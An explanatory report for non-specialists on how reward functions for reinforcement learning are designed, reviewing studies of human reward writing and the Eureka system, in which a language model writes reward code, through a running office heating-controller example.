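# Automated reward specification for people who are not reinforcement learning specialists

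## What a reward function is and why someone has to write it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have applied it to board games, stratospheric balloons and robots. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) lists energy grids, traffic lights and molecule design among the problems where it could exceed human performance. The reward function is a formula or short program, usually written by a person, that returns one number for each step. The learning algorithm maximises whatever the function returns, so a poorly written function can produce poor behaviour even when the algorithm works perfectly.

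Doctors, public health planners and energy engineers often know what a good result looks like in their field, but few know how to turn that knowledge into a reward function. Automated reward specification is a loose name for methods that do some of this work for them.

### A heating controller

For example, a program might run the heat pump of a small office building in winter, making one decision an hour. The *state* is the situation at that hour, described by the indoor and outdoor temperature, the price of electricity and the time of day. The *action* is the setting of the pump, such as off, half power or full power. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. If the policy runs for a day, the record of twenty-four states and actions is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the twenty-four hourly rewards is its *return*. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as high as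 possible on average.

Designers often shrink later rewards before adding them up. They multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the *discount factor*. Roy's rule of thumb is that the rewards that matter lie within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. With the office's hourly steps, that is about four days. With γ = 0.8 it is five hours, and a chill six hours away counts for about a quarter as much as one now. Training with that setting would give little credit for warming the building at three in the morning, when power is cheap, for people who arrive at nine. A building manager would be unlikely to guess that a training setting could decide this.

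Trial and error also takes many trials. If the controller needed 10,000 days of practice, training it in a real building would take about 27 years, and the building would be cold on the early days. Engineers therefore usually train in a *simulator*, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the chosen action. Using a simulator is not always an option. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) notes that simulators can be expensive to run, that building an accurate one often takes large amounts of real-world data, and that collecting examples of bad behaviour in the real world may be unsafe.

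Now the reward itself. The manager wants low bills and warm staff. A simple reward function for each hour is

$$R = -\text{cost} - w \times \text{discomfort}$$

Here cost is in euros and discomfort is in degree-hours: one hour at one degree below the agreed temperature makes one degree-hour. The number *w* is a weight that someone has to choose. Suppose that on a cold night the controller could follow either of two plans. Plan A heats steadily, costs 10 euros and leaves nobody cold. Plan B saves power, costs 4 euros and causes 5 degree-hours of cold. Without discounting, their returns are:

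| Weight *w* | Return of plan A | Return of plan B | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | −6.5 | B |
| 1.2 | −10 | −10 | tie |
| 2 | −10 | −14 | A |

The two plans score equally when 4 + 5*w* = 10, so *w* = 1.2. Training favours the cold office if *w* is lower than this and the warm office if it is higher. The weight is in effect the price, in euros, of one degree-hour of cold, and no temperature log or electricity tariff contains it.

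The algorithm cannot supply the reward function either. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", except that rewards must stay within bounds. They consider this a strength, because the same methods work for any goal, and a weakness, because it puts off the question of where a good reward comes from.

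Besides the weight, the formula contains a choice about how to measure discomfort. Five hours at one degree too cold and one hour at five degrees too cold both come to 5 degree-hours, so they receive the same penalty, though most office workers would not consider them equally bad. If the manager agrees with the workers, no value of *w* will help, and the discomfort term itself has to change. Squaring the shortfall, for instance, gives 5 in the mild case and 25 in the severe one.

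Much of the research literature passes over this step. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, observed that researchers had largely treated the reward as part of the problem they were given. According to Roy, most work still reports results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function. An office building does not come with one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, name the lack of suitable reward functions as one obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real problems.

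### The reward and the task score

The manager will decide whether to keep the finished controller by looking at the winter's bill and the number of complaints, not at its return. The measure a designer uses to judge the trained policy is the *task score*, which much of the literature calls fitness. It may be the same as the reward used in training, but there can be good reasons to keep the two separate.

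Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated creature in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature scores a point for every time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking scores nothing, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. They trained learners on each reward function and counted the points over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. The best function gave 1.0 or 0.5 in the two fed states, −0.01 for being hungry, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. It penalised thirst even though thirst is not part of the task score, as did every other function that beat the best one based only on food. Results were best when the rewards for the two hungry states differed by 0.04, and functions that rewarded quenched thirst too highly kept the creature from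 eating often enough.

Finding a good reward is therefore a search problem in its own right, the *reward design problem*. Singh and colleagues defined it in words. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods, gives it in modern notation:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

It reads most easily from the inside out. Take a candidate reward function *R* from the set 𝓡 of those under consideration. Train a policy on it in the environment *M*, which for the office is the building or its simulator; the result is 𝒜<sub>M</sub>(*R*). Judge that policy with the task score *F*. Training involves chance, so take the expected score, written 𝔼. The best reward function, *R*\*, is the one whose trained policies score highest. (Singh and colleagues counted the points earned while the creature was still learning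 as well; the newer version judges the policy that comes out of training.)

In the formula, a reward function matters only through the policy it produces, so the right one may look quite unlike the task score. The formula also takes *F* as an input, so an automated search for *R* still needs someone or something to define which results are good. The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate needs at least one training run, although trying all 3,240 was feasible on a tiny grid.

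### Stating the goal and guiding the learning

A designer who cares about the task score could train on it directly. For the office, the reward could be 1 at the end of a month with a low bill and few complaints, and 0 otherwise. But the controller makes 720 decisions in a thirty-day month, and a single number at the end gives almost no information about which of them were good. Such rewards are called sparse. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) cites advice from the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The paper adds that designers seldom follow this advice because learning from sparse rewards can be so hard.

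A reward function has two jobs: stating the goal and guiding the learning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that standard practice confounds them by using one function for both. In one of Sorg's examples, a chess program's reward for winning states the goal exactly but comes only once a game. An extra reward for capturing the opposing queen gives the program more feedback to learn from, although capturing queens is not the designer's goal.

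Adding intermediate rewards like these to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. One family of shaping terms provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but Booth and colleagues note that terms designers add ad hoc are likely to change it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a very small example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent can wait, which earns 0, or enter an intermediate state, which earns −1 per step. From there it can reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to a long wait. Suppose the designer adds a reward for the intermediate state equal to a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the wait is long enough, the best policy under the new reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever. Under the original reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

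*Reward hacking* is the usual term for a policy earning high reward in a way its designer did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the boat spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In the office, if the discomfort term relied on one thermometer in the lobby, a policy could earn a high return by heating the lobby and letting the other rooms go cold.

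A building manager is well placed to state the goal because they know which rooms matter, how cold is too cold, and what the owner will pay. Roy points out that the designer of a reward needs to know how to rate solutions, not how to find them, and rating solutions is a large part of any expert's work. But Leike and colleagues note that users often understand their objective only implicitly, and Sorg describes a self-driving car that uses the hard shoulder because nobody thought to rule it out. The manager would still recognise a similar mistake on seeing it.

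Guiding the learning requires a different kind of knowledge, about the learner. In another of Sorg's simulations, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or master the longer routine of carrying worms to a fishing spot and eating fish, worth 1.0 each. When the agent had up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function led it to live on worms. From 26,000 steps on, the best one led it to fish, although the worth of each food had not changed. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions on a version of the food-and-water task and found that the rankings were largely uncorrelated across training settings, for instance when they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8. Expertise in heating or medicine doesn't help with this. Reinforcement learning specialists also find it difficult, and mostly proceed by trial and error.

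### What automation can take over

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the specialist's routine, called *iterative reward design*, as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, judging the policy's behaviour and revising the reward. "Automated reward specification" can mean automating quite different parts of this work.

One part is choosing the terms, meaning the quantities that enter the reward. For the office these are cost and discomfort, and perhaps wear on the heat pump. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a guided procedure for turning a task description into measurable terms, and treats setting the weights as a separate step.

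Weights can be inferred from comparisons. If the manager is shown plans A and B and prefers A, then *w* must be above 1.2. The manager then compares plan A with a plan that costs 4 euros and causes only 3 degree-hours of cold. These two tie at *w* = 2, so if the manager picks the cheaper plan, *w* lies between 1.2 and 2. Each answer is a *preference label*, and the manager never has to see the formula. Other methods tune the weights by search, without asking anyone. They train a policy for each set of weights they try and keep the weights that give the best task score.

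A third possibility is to have a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write software, write the reward function from a description of the task, including both its terms and their weights. Eureka, a system from 2023, made this approach prominent. It chooses among candidate reward functions by task score, so it needs a score that captures what the designer wants.

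The remaining task is to judge the results. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give this task to a model that can interpret images. The model examines recordings of the trained policy and rates how well the behaviour fits the instructions. They do this because numerical scores miss things. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid had to push a package gently to a target. Rewards from Eureka produced a policy that threw the package there, and the benchmark counted this as success.

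A method may automate one of these parts and leave the rest to its user, so the label "automated" is a poor guide to how much a particular person still has to know. This report focuses on the *domain practitioner*, someone expert in the field of application, such as a clinician, a grid operator or the manager of the office building, but not in reinforcement learning. Some domain practitioners program well, but they lack experience of how a learner responds to a reward. Shi and Knox, who write of "non-experts", call reward design "largely restricted to experts", and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that human "stakeholders" should be able to specify the outcomes they want. In experiments, though, reinforcement learning researchers or simulated users often take the practitioner's place. A simulated user is a hidden formula or a language model that supplies the answers a person would otherwise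 give. Unlike a building manager, a hidden formula can compare ten thousand pairs of heating plans without tiring or misreading a question.

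## How well people write reward functions by hand

Few studies have observed people writing reward functions. The best-known ones observed reinforcement learning specialists or members of the public, not clinicians or grid operators working on problems from their own fields.

### What specialists report

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, and 15 had started from one that someone else wrote. Eighteen judged candidate reward functions by watching what the agent did after training, while only two scored example trajectories.

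*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites this survey for the 92% and adds that 89% of respondents called their rewards suboptimal. The second figure is not in the survey. Respondents could tick several answers to a question about whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole. When performance stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. Four answered no. If everyone else ticked at least one yes, 20 of the 24 respondents (83%) had seen suboptimal behaviour. The 89% probably counts ticks instead of people, since 31 of the 35 ticks were a yes. Eleven of those 31 were for changes to the algorithm or its settings, so even the 83% does not measure how many respondents had suboptimal rewards.

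### Thirty specialists and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also set a test, because self-reports cannot show whether the finished rewards were any good. They recruited 30 people at four American research universities: 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Calling them "experts" is slightly generous, because passing an in-depth class on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify.

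Each participant had an hour to train an agent on a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water task, in which the agent scores points only for being fed and cannot eat while thirsty. In this version, the agent lives for 200 steps and, after drinking, has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They could watch the task score change on the screen as the agent trained. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

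Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that did not encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under that reward earned fewer points than the agent could have earned. The researchers computed these best policies directly, so bad luck in training cannot explain the failures. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions encoded the task, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The program moved the food and water at random for each new agent, so a participant could see good behaviour on an easy layout and submit a reward function that failed on a hard one.

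Nearly all the participants (97%) added shaping, although they didn't need to. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task score.

### Scoring each moment by how good it looks

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking the four states, with the highest number for the best state and the lowest for the worst. One participant considered being neither hungry nor thirsty the best state (1.0) and being both the worst (−1.0). This participant thought quenching thirst was more important than being fed, so "hungry but not thirsty" got 0.3 and "fed but thirsty" got −0.35. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the reasoning behind the numbers sounds sensible.

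A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose thirst returns exactly ten steps after each drink and the food is six steps from the water. An agent that behaves as intended needs 17 steps for a round trip: one to drink, six to walk to the food, four to eat and six to walk back thirsty. Another agent spends the same 17 steps drinking.

| State | Reward per step | Steps on a round trip | Steps at the water |
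|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 7 | 17 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Return** | | **0.1** | **5.1** |

The agent that never eats earns much more reward overall, because it can keep collecting the small reward for drinking at each step. Being fed has the highest reward, but it lasts only four steps, and the walk back takes six steps in the worst state.

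Changing the 0.3 to −0.3 makes the round trip return −4.1 and standing at the water return −5.1, so the agent that eats now gets the higher return. The four states are still in the same order, from 1.0 down to −1.0, so the participant could not have worked out which number to use by ranking them. The right number depends on how long the agent spends in each state.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main cause of the invalid rewards. They note that Knox and Stone had earlier found the same short-sightedness in non-specialists giving feedback to a learning agent. Training in reinforcement learning evidently doesn't prevent this mistake. A clinician who scored a patient's condition every hour could easily make it too.

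### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward function can encode the task and still train agents badly. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it beats some alternative in the learning setup where its designer tried it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of setups. They found that changing the algorithm scrambles the ranking of reward functions, just as changing the discount factor does. They trained agents with four algorithms on each of 107 reward functions that participants had tried during the sessions, then compared the rankings. The correlation between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

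With one reward function, agents using the DDQN algorithm were fed for an average of 232,055 of a million training steps, while agents using the A2C algorithm were fed for 107. Thirty more runs with each algorithm confirmed the gap.

The participants also overfitted their reward functions. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid on at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had an earlier attempt that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward function that gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that gave 1,031.

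The test is harsh because the researchers discarded each participant's own algorithm and settings, so a reward that worked well in its author's chosen setup could still count as overfitted. When they averaged performance over the three algorithms instead, the figure fell to 11 of 24 (46%). Overfitting may not matter to someone who needs a single working controller, unless a supplier updates the learning software and the old reward stops working.

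### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Research teams who spend months on a problem might write better reward functions than students who have an hour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers in which such teams applied reinforcement learning to driving, and examined ten of them in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them.

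All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had chosen some terms and then adjusted the terms or weights by hand until they were satisfied with the learned policy. Booth and colleagues later wrote that all the surveyed publications reported trial and error, but the survey covered 19 papers and only these eight teams described their process. Only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine teams for the missing details.

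They then compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate returns for both drives under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashed a higher return. This check requires no training run. Someone has to calculate the returns, but anyone who knows driving can tell that the ranking is wrong.

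The two reward functions that passed failed a harder test, which asks how many crashes a reward will tolerate before it favours staying parked. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

$$G(\text{parked}) = p \, G(\text{success}) + (1-p) \, G(\text{crash})$$

and *G* is the return of a drive. Say that staying parked returns 0, a completed one-kilometre trip returns 10 and a crash halfway returns −10. Then *p* is 0.5, and the reward is indifferent between parking and a car that crashes once every 1.5 kilometres. For the break-even point to be 1,000 kilometres per crash, the crash would have to return nearly −10,000.

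Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allows a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, but neither point comes close to explaining so large a gap.

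Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small. A policy crashes constantly early in training, and if crashes are heavily penalised it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty step by step as the driving improves. They object that designers of the published rewards use one number both to represent how bad a crash is and to help an untrained policy learn. At least 13 of the 19 papers had shaping terms in their rewards. One penalised changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Eight of these 13 papers were among the ten studied closely, and none of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward.

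Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: when designers tune a shaping term that they keep separate, and when watching a policy changes their minds about what counts as good performance.

### People without AI training

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested how well people without AI expertise write reward functions. They compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the task ends.

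The main study had 15 participants from Prolific, a website for recruiting research volunteers. Ten had never taken a course on AI. They watched videos of three tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. They specified the behaviour in each video twice, once as a goal and once as a reward function. For the goal, they selected facts from a list. For the reward function, they filled in a table of points for pairs of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. The researchers counted a reward function as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video, and they checked goals against the correct list of facts.

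They also ran two variants. In one, the videos showed when a fact stopped being true. The other used only the suitcase task, and participants gave points to facts alone, without actions.

| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Videos show facts becoming false | 5 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Suitcase task, points for facts alone | 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

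Participants did badly at specifying goals in the main study because many described the steps instead of the end state. For example, they selected "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end of the video. In a reward table, giving points for an intermediate step can be harmless. Participants did about equally well with goals and rewards once the videos made the changes visible. Another 15 people did the reverse task, picking which of three videos matched a given specification. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

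Participants nevertheless strongly preferred goals. In the main study, writing a reward took 1.8 times as long as writing a goal, and participants rated its mental demand at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier.

Rani and colleagues also define two ways in which a correct specification can be flawed:

- A specification is *underspecified* if the intended behaviour is optimal under it but other behaviours are too. If a heating reward counted only discomfort and ignored cost, a frugal plan that kept everyone warm would tie with a wasteful one.
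- A specification is *overspecified* if it singles out the intended behaviour but a smaller specification would have done so as well. Size here means the number of facts in a goal, or the number of non-zero entries in a reward table.

Underspecification is the more dangerous flaw, because the agent may choose a behaviour that nobody wanted. Overspecification can rule out good solutions that the designer had not thought of. People said too much more often than too little, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Of the 45 rewards in the main study, 24 were wrong, 16 were overspecified, four were underspecified, and one was correct and included nothing unnecessary.

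So "as accurate as goals" does not mean accurate. The samples are also small, and finding no difference among five or 15 people is weak evidence that none exists. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and list the study's simplifications: nothing in the three tasks happened by chance, participants could easily take in every fact, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop. Standing at the water forever is a loop, so the study left out a problem that many of the specialists ran into.

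Each reward also had to reproduce only one run from one starting point, and participants had already seen that run. A computer then worked out the best behaviour exactly, so participants had to state a goal but not guide a learner towards it. In both this study and the specialists' study, 47% of rewards were correct. The match is a coincidence, and comparing the two figures can't show which group is better, because the specialists' rewards had to work for every layout of a task in which the agent became thirsty at random.

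When non-specialists were given the reward terms and a small, predictable task, about half to two-thirds of their attempts worked, so the claim that they cannot write rewards is too strong. But sepsis treatment and power grid control are long and uncertain tasks, and nobody supplies the terms in advance. They are much closer to the tasks on which specialists went wrong.

### One environment at a time

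Some researchers have tried to simplify the designer's job rather than automate it. A designer usually wants one reward that works in several environments, but a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In an early example, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment and a program combined them.

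The program treats each of these rewards as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer's reward for an environment produces behaviour there that is good, or nearly good, by the true standard:

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, R(\xi_i; \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is a guess at the true weights, and θ̃<sub>i</sub> are the weights the designer chose for environment *M*<sub>i</sub>. ξ<sub>i</sub> is the trajectory those weights produce, and *R* is its return under the guess. β represents how reliable the designer is. A guess gains support if it gives high returns to the trajectories from all the environments. The program also corrects for guesses that would give a high return to almost any trajectory. The robot then acts on the average of the guesses, weighted by their support.

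Suppose an office manager tunes a heating system's reward function for a freezing Monday and again for a mild Sunday. The penalty the manager sets for discomfort on Monday narrows the range of suitable penalties much more than the one set for Sunday, when almost any penalty gives acceptable behaviour.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Using sliders to set the weights, 30 people designed rewards for a navigation task with five grids, and 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Compared with writing one reward for all environments together, the separate method took 51.4% less time on average. Its *regret*, the return lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8% lower in new environments. The inference program alone could have produced part of this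 improvement, so the researchers also applied it to the jointly designed rewards, and the separate method still did better.

Further experiments on the grids showed smaller gains. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two features, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. The method clearly saved time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

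Participants in these studies saw the desired trajectory on screen, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. They didn't have to choose the reward terms either. The results are good evidence that people without special training can tune weights when they see the effect immediately, as they did with the planners in these studies, but a training run may take hours.

Someone also has to choose the environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that picks the ones most likely to expose a flaw in the reward. These were often edge cases that a simple measure of difficulty rated as easy. The tests used simulated designers. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) covers a more recent aid, a score shown to designers that measures how closely their reward's ranking of trajectories matches their own.

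### Goals with priorities instead of numbers

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, let users specify rewards without choosing any numbers. Users drag blocks on a screen to state goals for a household robot and mark each goal as high, medium or low priority. The software turns these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. It also fixes the discount factor, and a solver finds the policy, usually in a fraction of a second. In one version of the interface, users also list the states and actions that matter, while in a simpler version they give only the goals.

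The researchers compared both versions with step-by-step instructions and "if this happens, do that" rules, two common ways of programming a robot. They analysed the work of 409 online participants, of whom 34% had some programming experience and 7.6% had some experience of reinforcement learning. Each person used one interface for three of ten simulated chores, such as taking coffee to someone whose location varied. A program with random starting conditions had to succeed in all five trials to count as correct.

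| Interface | Correct programs | Average length in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 72% | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 |
| Goals, states and actions | 51% | 8.7 |

Removing the states and actions clearly helped. Ayalew and colleagues call the goals-only version a viable alternative to ordinary programming, which is fair for chores with many possible situations. When a toy could be in any of several rooms, goals worked better than if-then rules. Overall, though, people wrote significantly more correct programs with step-by-step instructions, and they finished no faster with goals.

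Of the incorrect goals-only programs, 34% listed every step as a goal, much as Rani and colleagues' participants did with the suitcase. Another common error was failing to prioritise the goals clearly, even though there were only three priority levels. In 20% of the incorrect programs, a goal made sense to the user but not from the robot's position, because the robot could sense only the room it was in and had no memory. Participants could watch the simulated robot go wrong, but they had no debugging tool to help them trace the behaviour to a particular goal.

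## Eureka: a language model that writes and revises reward code

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in 2023, automates most of iterative reward design. A language model writes and revises the reward code, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policies, and a formula scores the resulting policies on the task. The language model was an early version of GPT-4. Much stronger models have appeared since, but many later methods still follow Eureka's loop.

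### One round of the search

Eureka starts from a short description of the task, part of the simulator's code and a task score. The descriptions are plain sentences, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible". The scores are short formulas. For the running humanoid, the score is the distance gained at each step. For a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, it is 1 if the door has moved far enough and 0 otherwise.

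The language model reads the simulator's code to find out which quantities exist and what they are called. A script first cuts the code down to the part that computes what the robot observes, leaving out any existing reward. The prompt adds general advice but nothing about the particular task. For example, the reward may use only quantities that exist in the simulator, and it must return the value of each component as well as the total.

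The language model then writes 16 reward programs, each without seeing the others. Some of them crash, but it is unlikely that all 16 will. If each had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in about one of every 65,000 batches. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first batch worked.

Eureka trains a policy with each working program, scores each policy on the task and keeps the program whose policy scored highest. The language model receives this program and a record of the policy's training, then writes 16 new versions. After five rounds, the search returns the best reward program. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task and kept the best result, so they considered up to 400 reward programs per task.

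*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from a run with a smaller batch. The task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The language model wrote eight reward programs, all of which passed the check for coding errors, and Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps. The policy trained on the best program, A, succeeded in 89% of its attempts, while the policy trained on the worst, H, never succeeded, a difference that only training revealed. Eureka kept only A. It then gave the language model a record of how the values of A's components, which included "reach", "press" and "center", had changed during training, and the model revised A.

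Each candidate gets only one training run during the search, so Eureka can throw away a good reward after an unlucky run.

### Feedback on each component

Eureka records the value of every reward component at regular intervals during training and passes these numbers to the language model, because a success rate of 0% does not show what to change.

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the reward for the running humanoid had two components: *e* to the power of the forward speed, and *e* to the power of the torso's height, which was meant to keep the robot upright. During training the speed component climbed from about 1 to 204, while the height component stayed close to 3.3. Eureka's prompt gives the language model rules of thumb for such cases. If a component hardly changes, the learner cannot improve it as written, so the language model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component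 is much larger than the others, the language model should shrink it.

The language model divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials. At the same speed and height, the two components would now be about 2.9 and 1.1. It also added a penalty for energetic movements. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

When Ma and colleagues removed the feedback on components and reported only the task score, results on nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average. Revising also worked better than writing more first drafts, since two rounds of 16 programs beat a single batch of 32.

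### Results against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks. Nine were standard tasks such as walking, flying and balancing, and 20 required a pair of robot hands to do things like opening a bottle or passing an object. They compared Eureka's rewards with the *reference rewards*, the hand-written rewards that come with the benchmarks. The benchmarks' own designers, who are reinforcement learning researchers, wrote these. To put different tasks on one scale, Ma and colleagues used a normalised score:

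$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{task score alone}}{|\text{human} - \text{task score alone}|}$$

Each term is a policy's task score. "Task score alone" refers to a policy trained only on the task score, without a designed reward. A result of 1 means Eureka's reward did as well as the human one, and 0 means it did no better than the task score alone.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka did as well as or better than the human rewards on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure evidently counts ties as wins. For the 52%, they limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 because a few tasks had extreme values, such as 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward.

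The comparison was unfair in both directions. Ma and colleagues used training settings that suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka's search picked its entry from up to 400 candidates using the same task score that decided the comparison, while the human entry was a single reward.

Many of the winning rewards had little in common with the human ones. On some tasks, Eureka's reward was negatively correlated with the human reward, meaning it tended to be high where the human reward was low, but it still trained a better policy. A practitioner therefore can't tell whether a reward program will work by checking whether it resembles an expert's.

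Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. In one task, a pair of hands had to pour from a kettle into a bucket. The reference reward led to success in 11% of attempts, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. If this holds outside robotics, it is good news for domain practitioners, whose expertise lies in knowing which quantities matter. However, the evidence comes from rewards that robotics researchers wrote.

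### Other ways to automate the reward

Researchers used computers to search for reward functions long before 2023. Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved small reward programs in 2010, but a search that changes programs blindly has to test many of them. AutoRL, which Faust, Francis and Mehta presented in 2019, tunes the numbers in a reward whose components a person has chosen. For the heating controller, this kind of search could find a good weight for the discomfort term but could not discover that the term should be squared. A language model can make either change and can use the task description to predict which changes are sensible.

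Another approach uses the language model itself as the reward instead of having it write a reward program. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how Kwon and colleagues did this in 2023. The user states the desired behaviour in a prompt, and the model assesses the learner's situation and supplies the reward signal, so the user doesn't need to write a formula or read any code. But training can take millions of steps, and a large model is much slower and more expensive to run than a few lines of code. Lee and colleagues point out that people can read a reward program, and that a language model's own scores tend to be too coarse for teaching detailed movements.

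Text2Reward, which Xie and colleagues developed at about the same time as Eureka, also has a language model write reward code from a task description and the environment's code. The main difference is that a person watches the trained policy and comments on it in ordinary language, and the language model uses those comments to revise the reward. This suits a practitioner who can recognise good behaviour but can't express it as a score, but someone has to wait for each training run to finish and then watch the result.

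Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with written comments on how a humanoid ran, keeping the comments colloquial so that they required no expertise. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of the resulting policy with videos of one trained by ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments because its gait looked safer and more stable, although it ran a little slower. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, and the students only chose between the videos.

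### What Eureka still requires

To use Eureka for the office heating system, the building manager would need a simulator of the building, code that names the relevant quantities, a task score and a lot of computing power.

The task score is the hardest of these to supply. Robot tasks often have an obvious one, such as distance covered. But the manager cares about both the bill and the complaints, and to combine them into a single score, the manager has to decide how many euros one complaint is worth. The weight *w* in the original reward set the same trade-off. Eureka can take over the shaping, but it can't make this choice for the manager. If the manager leaves complaints out of the score, the language model can shrink the discomfort component whenever that lowers the bill.

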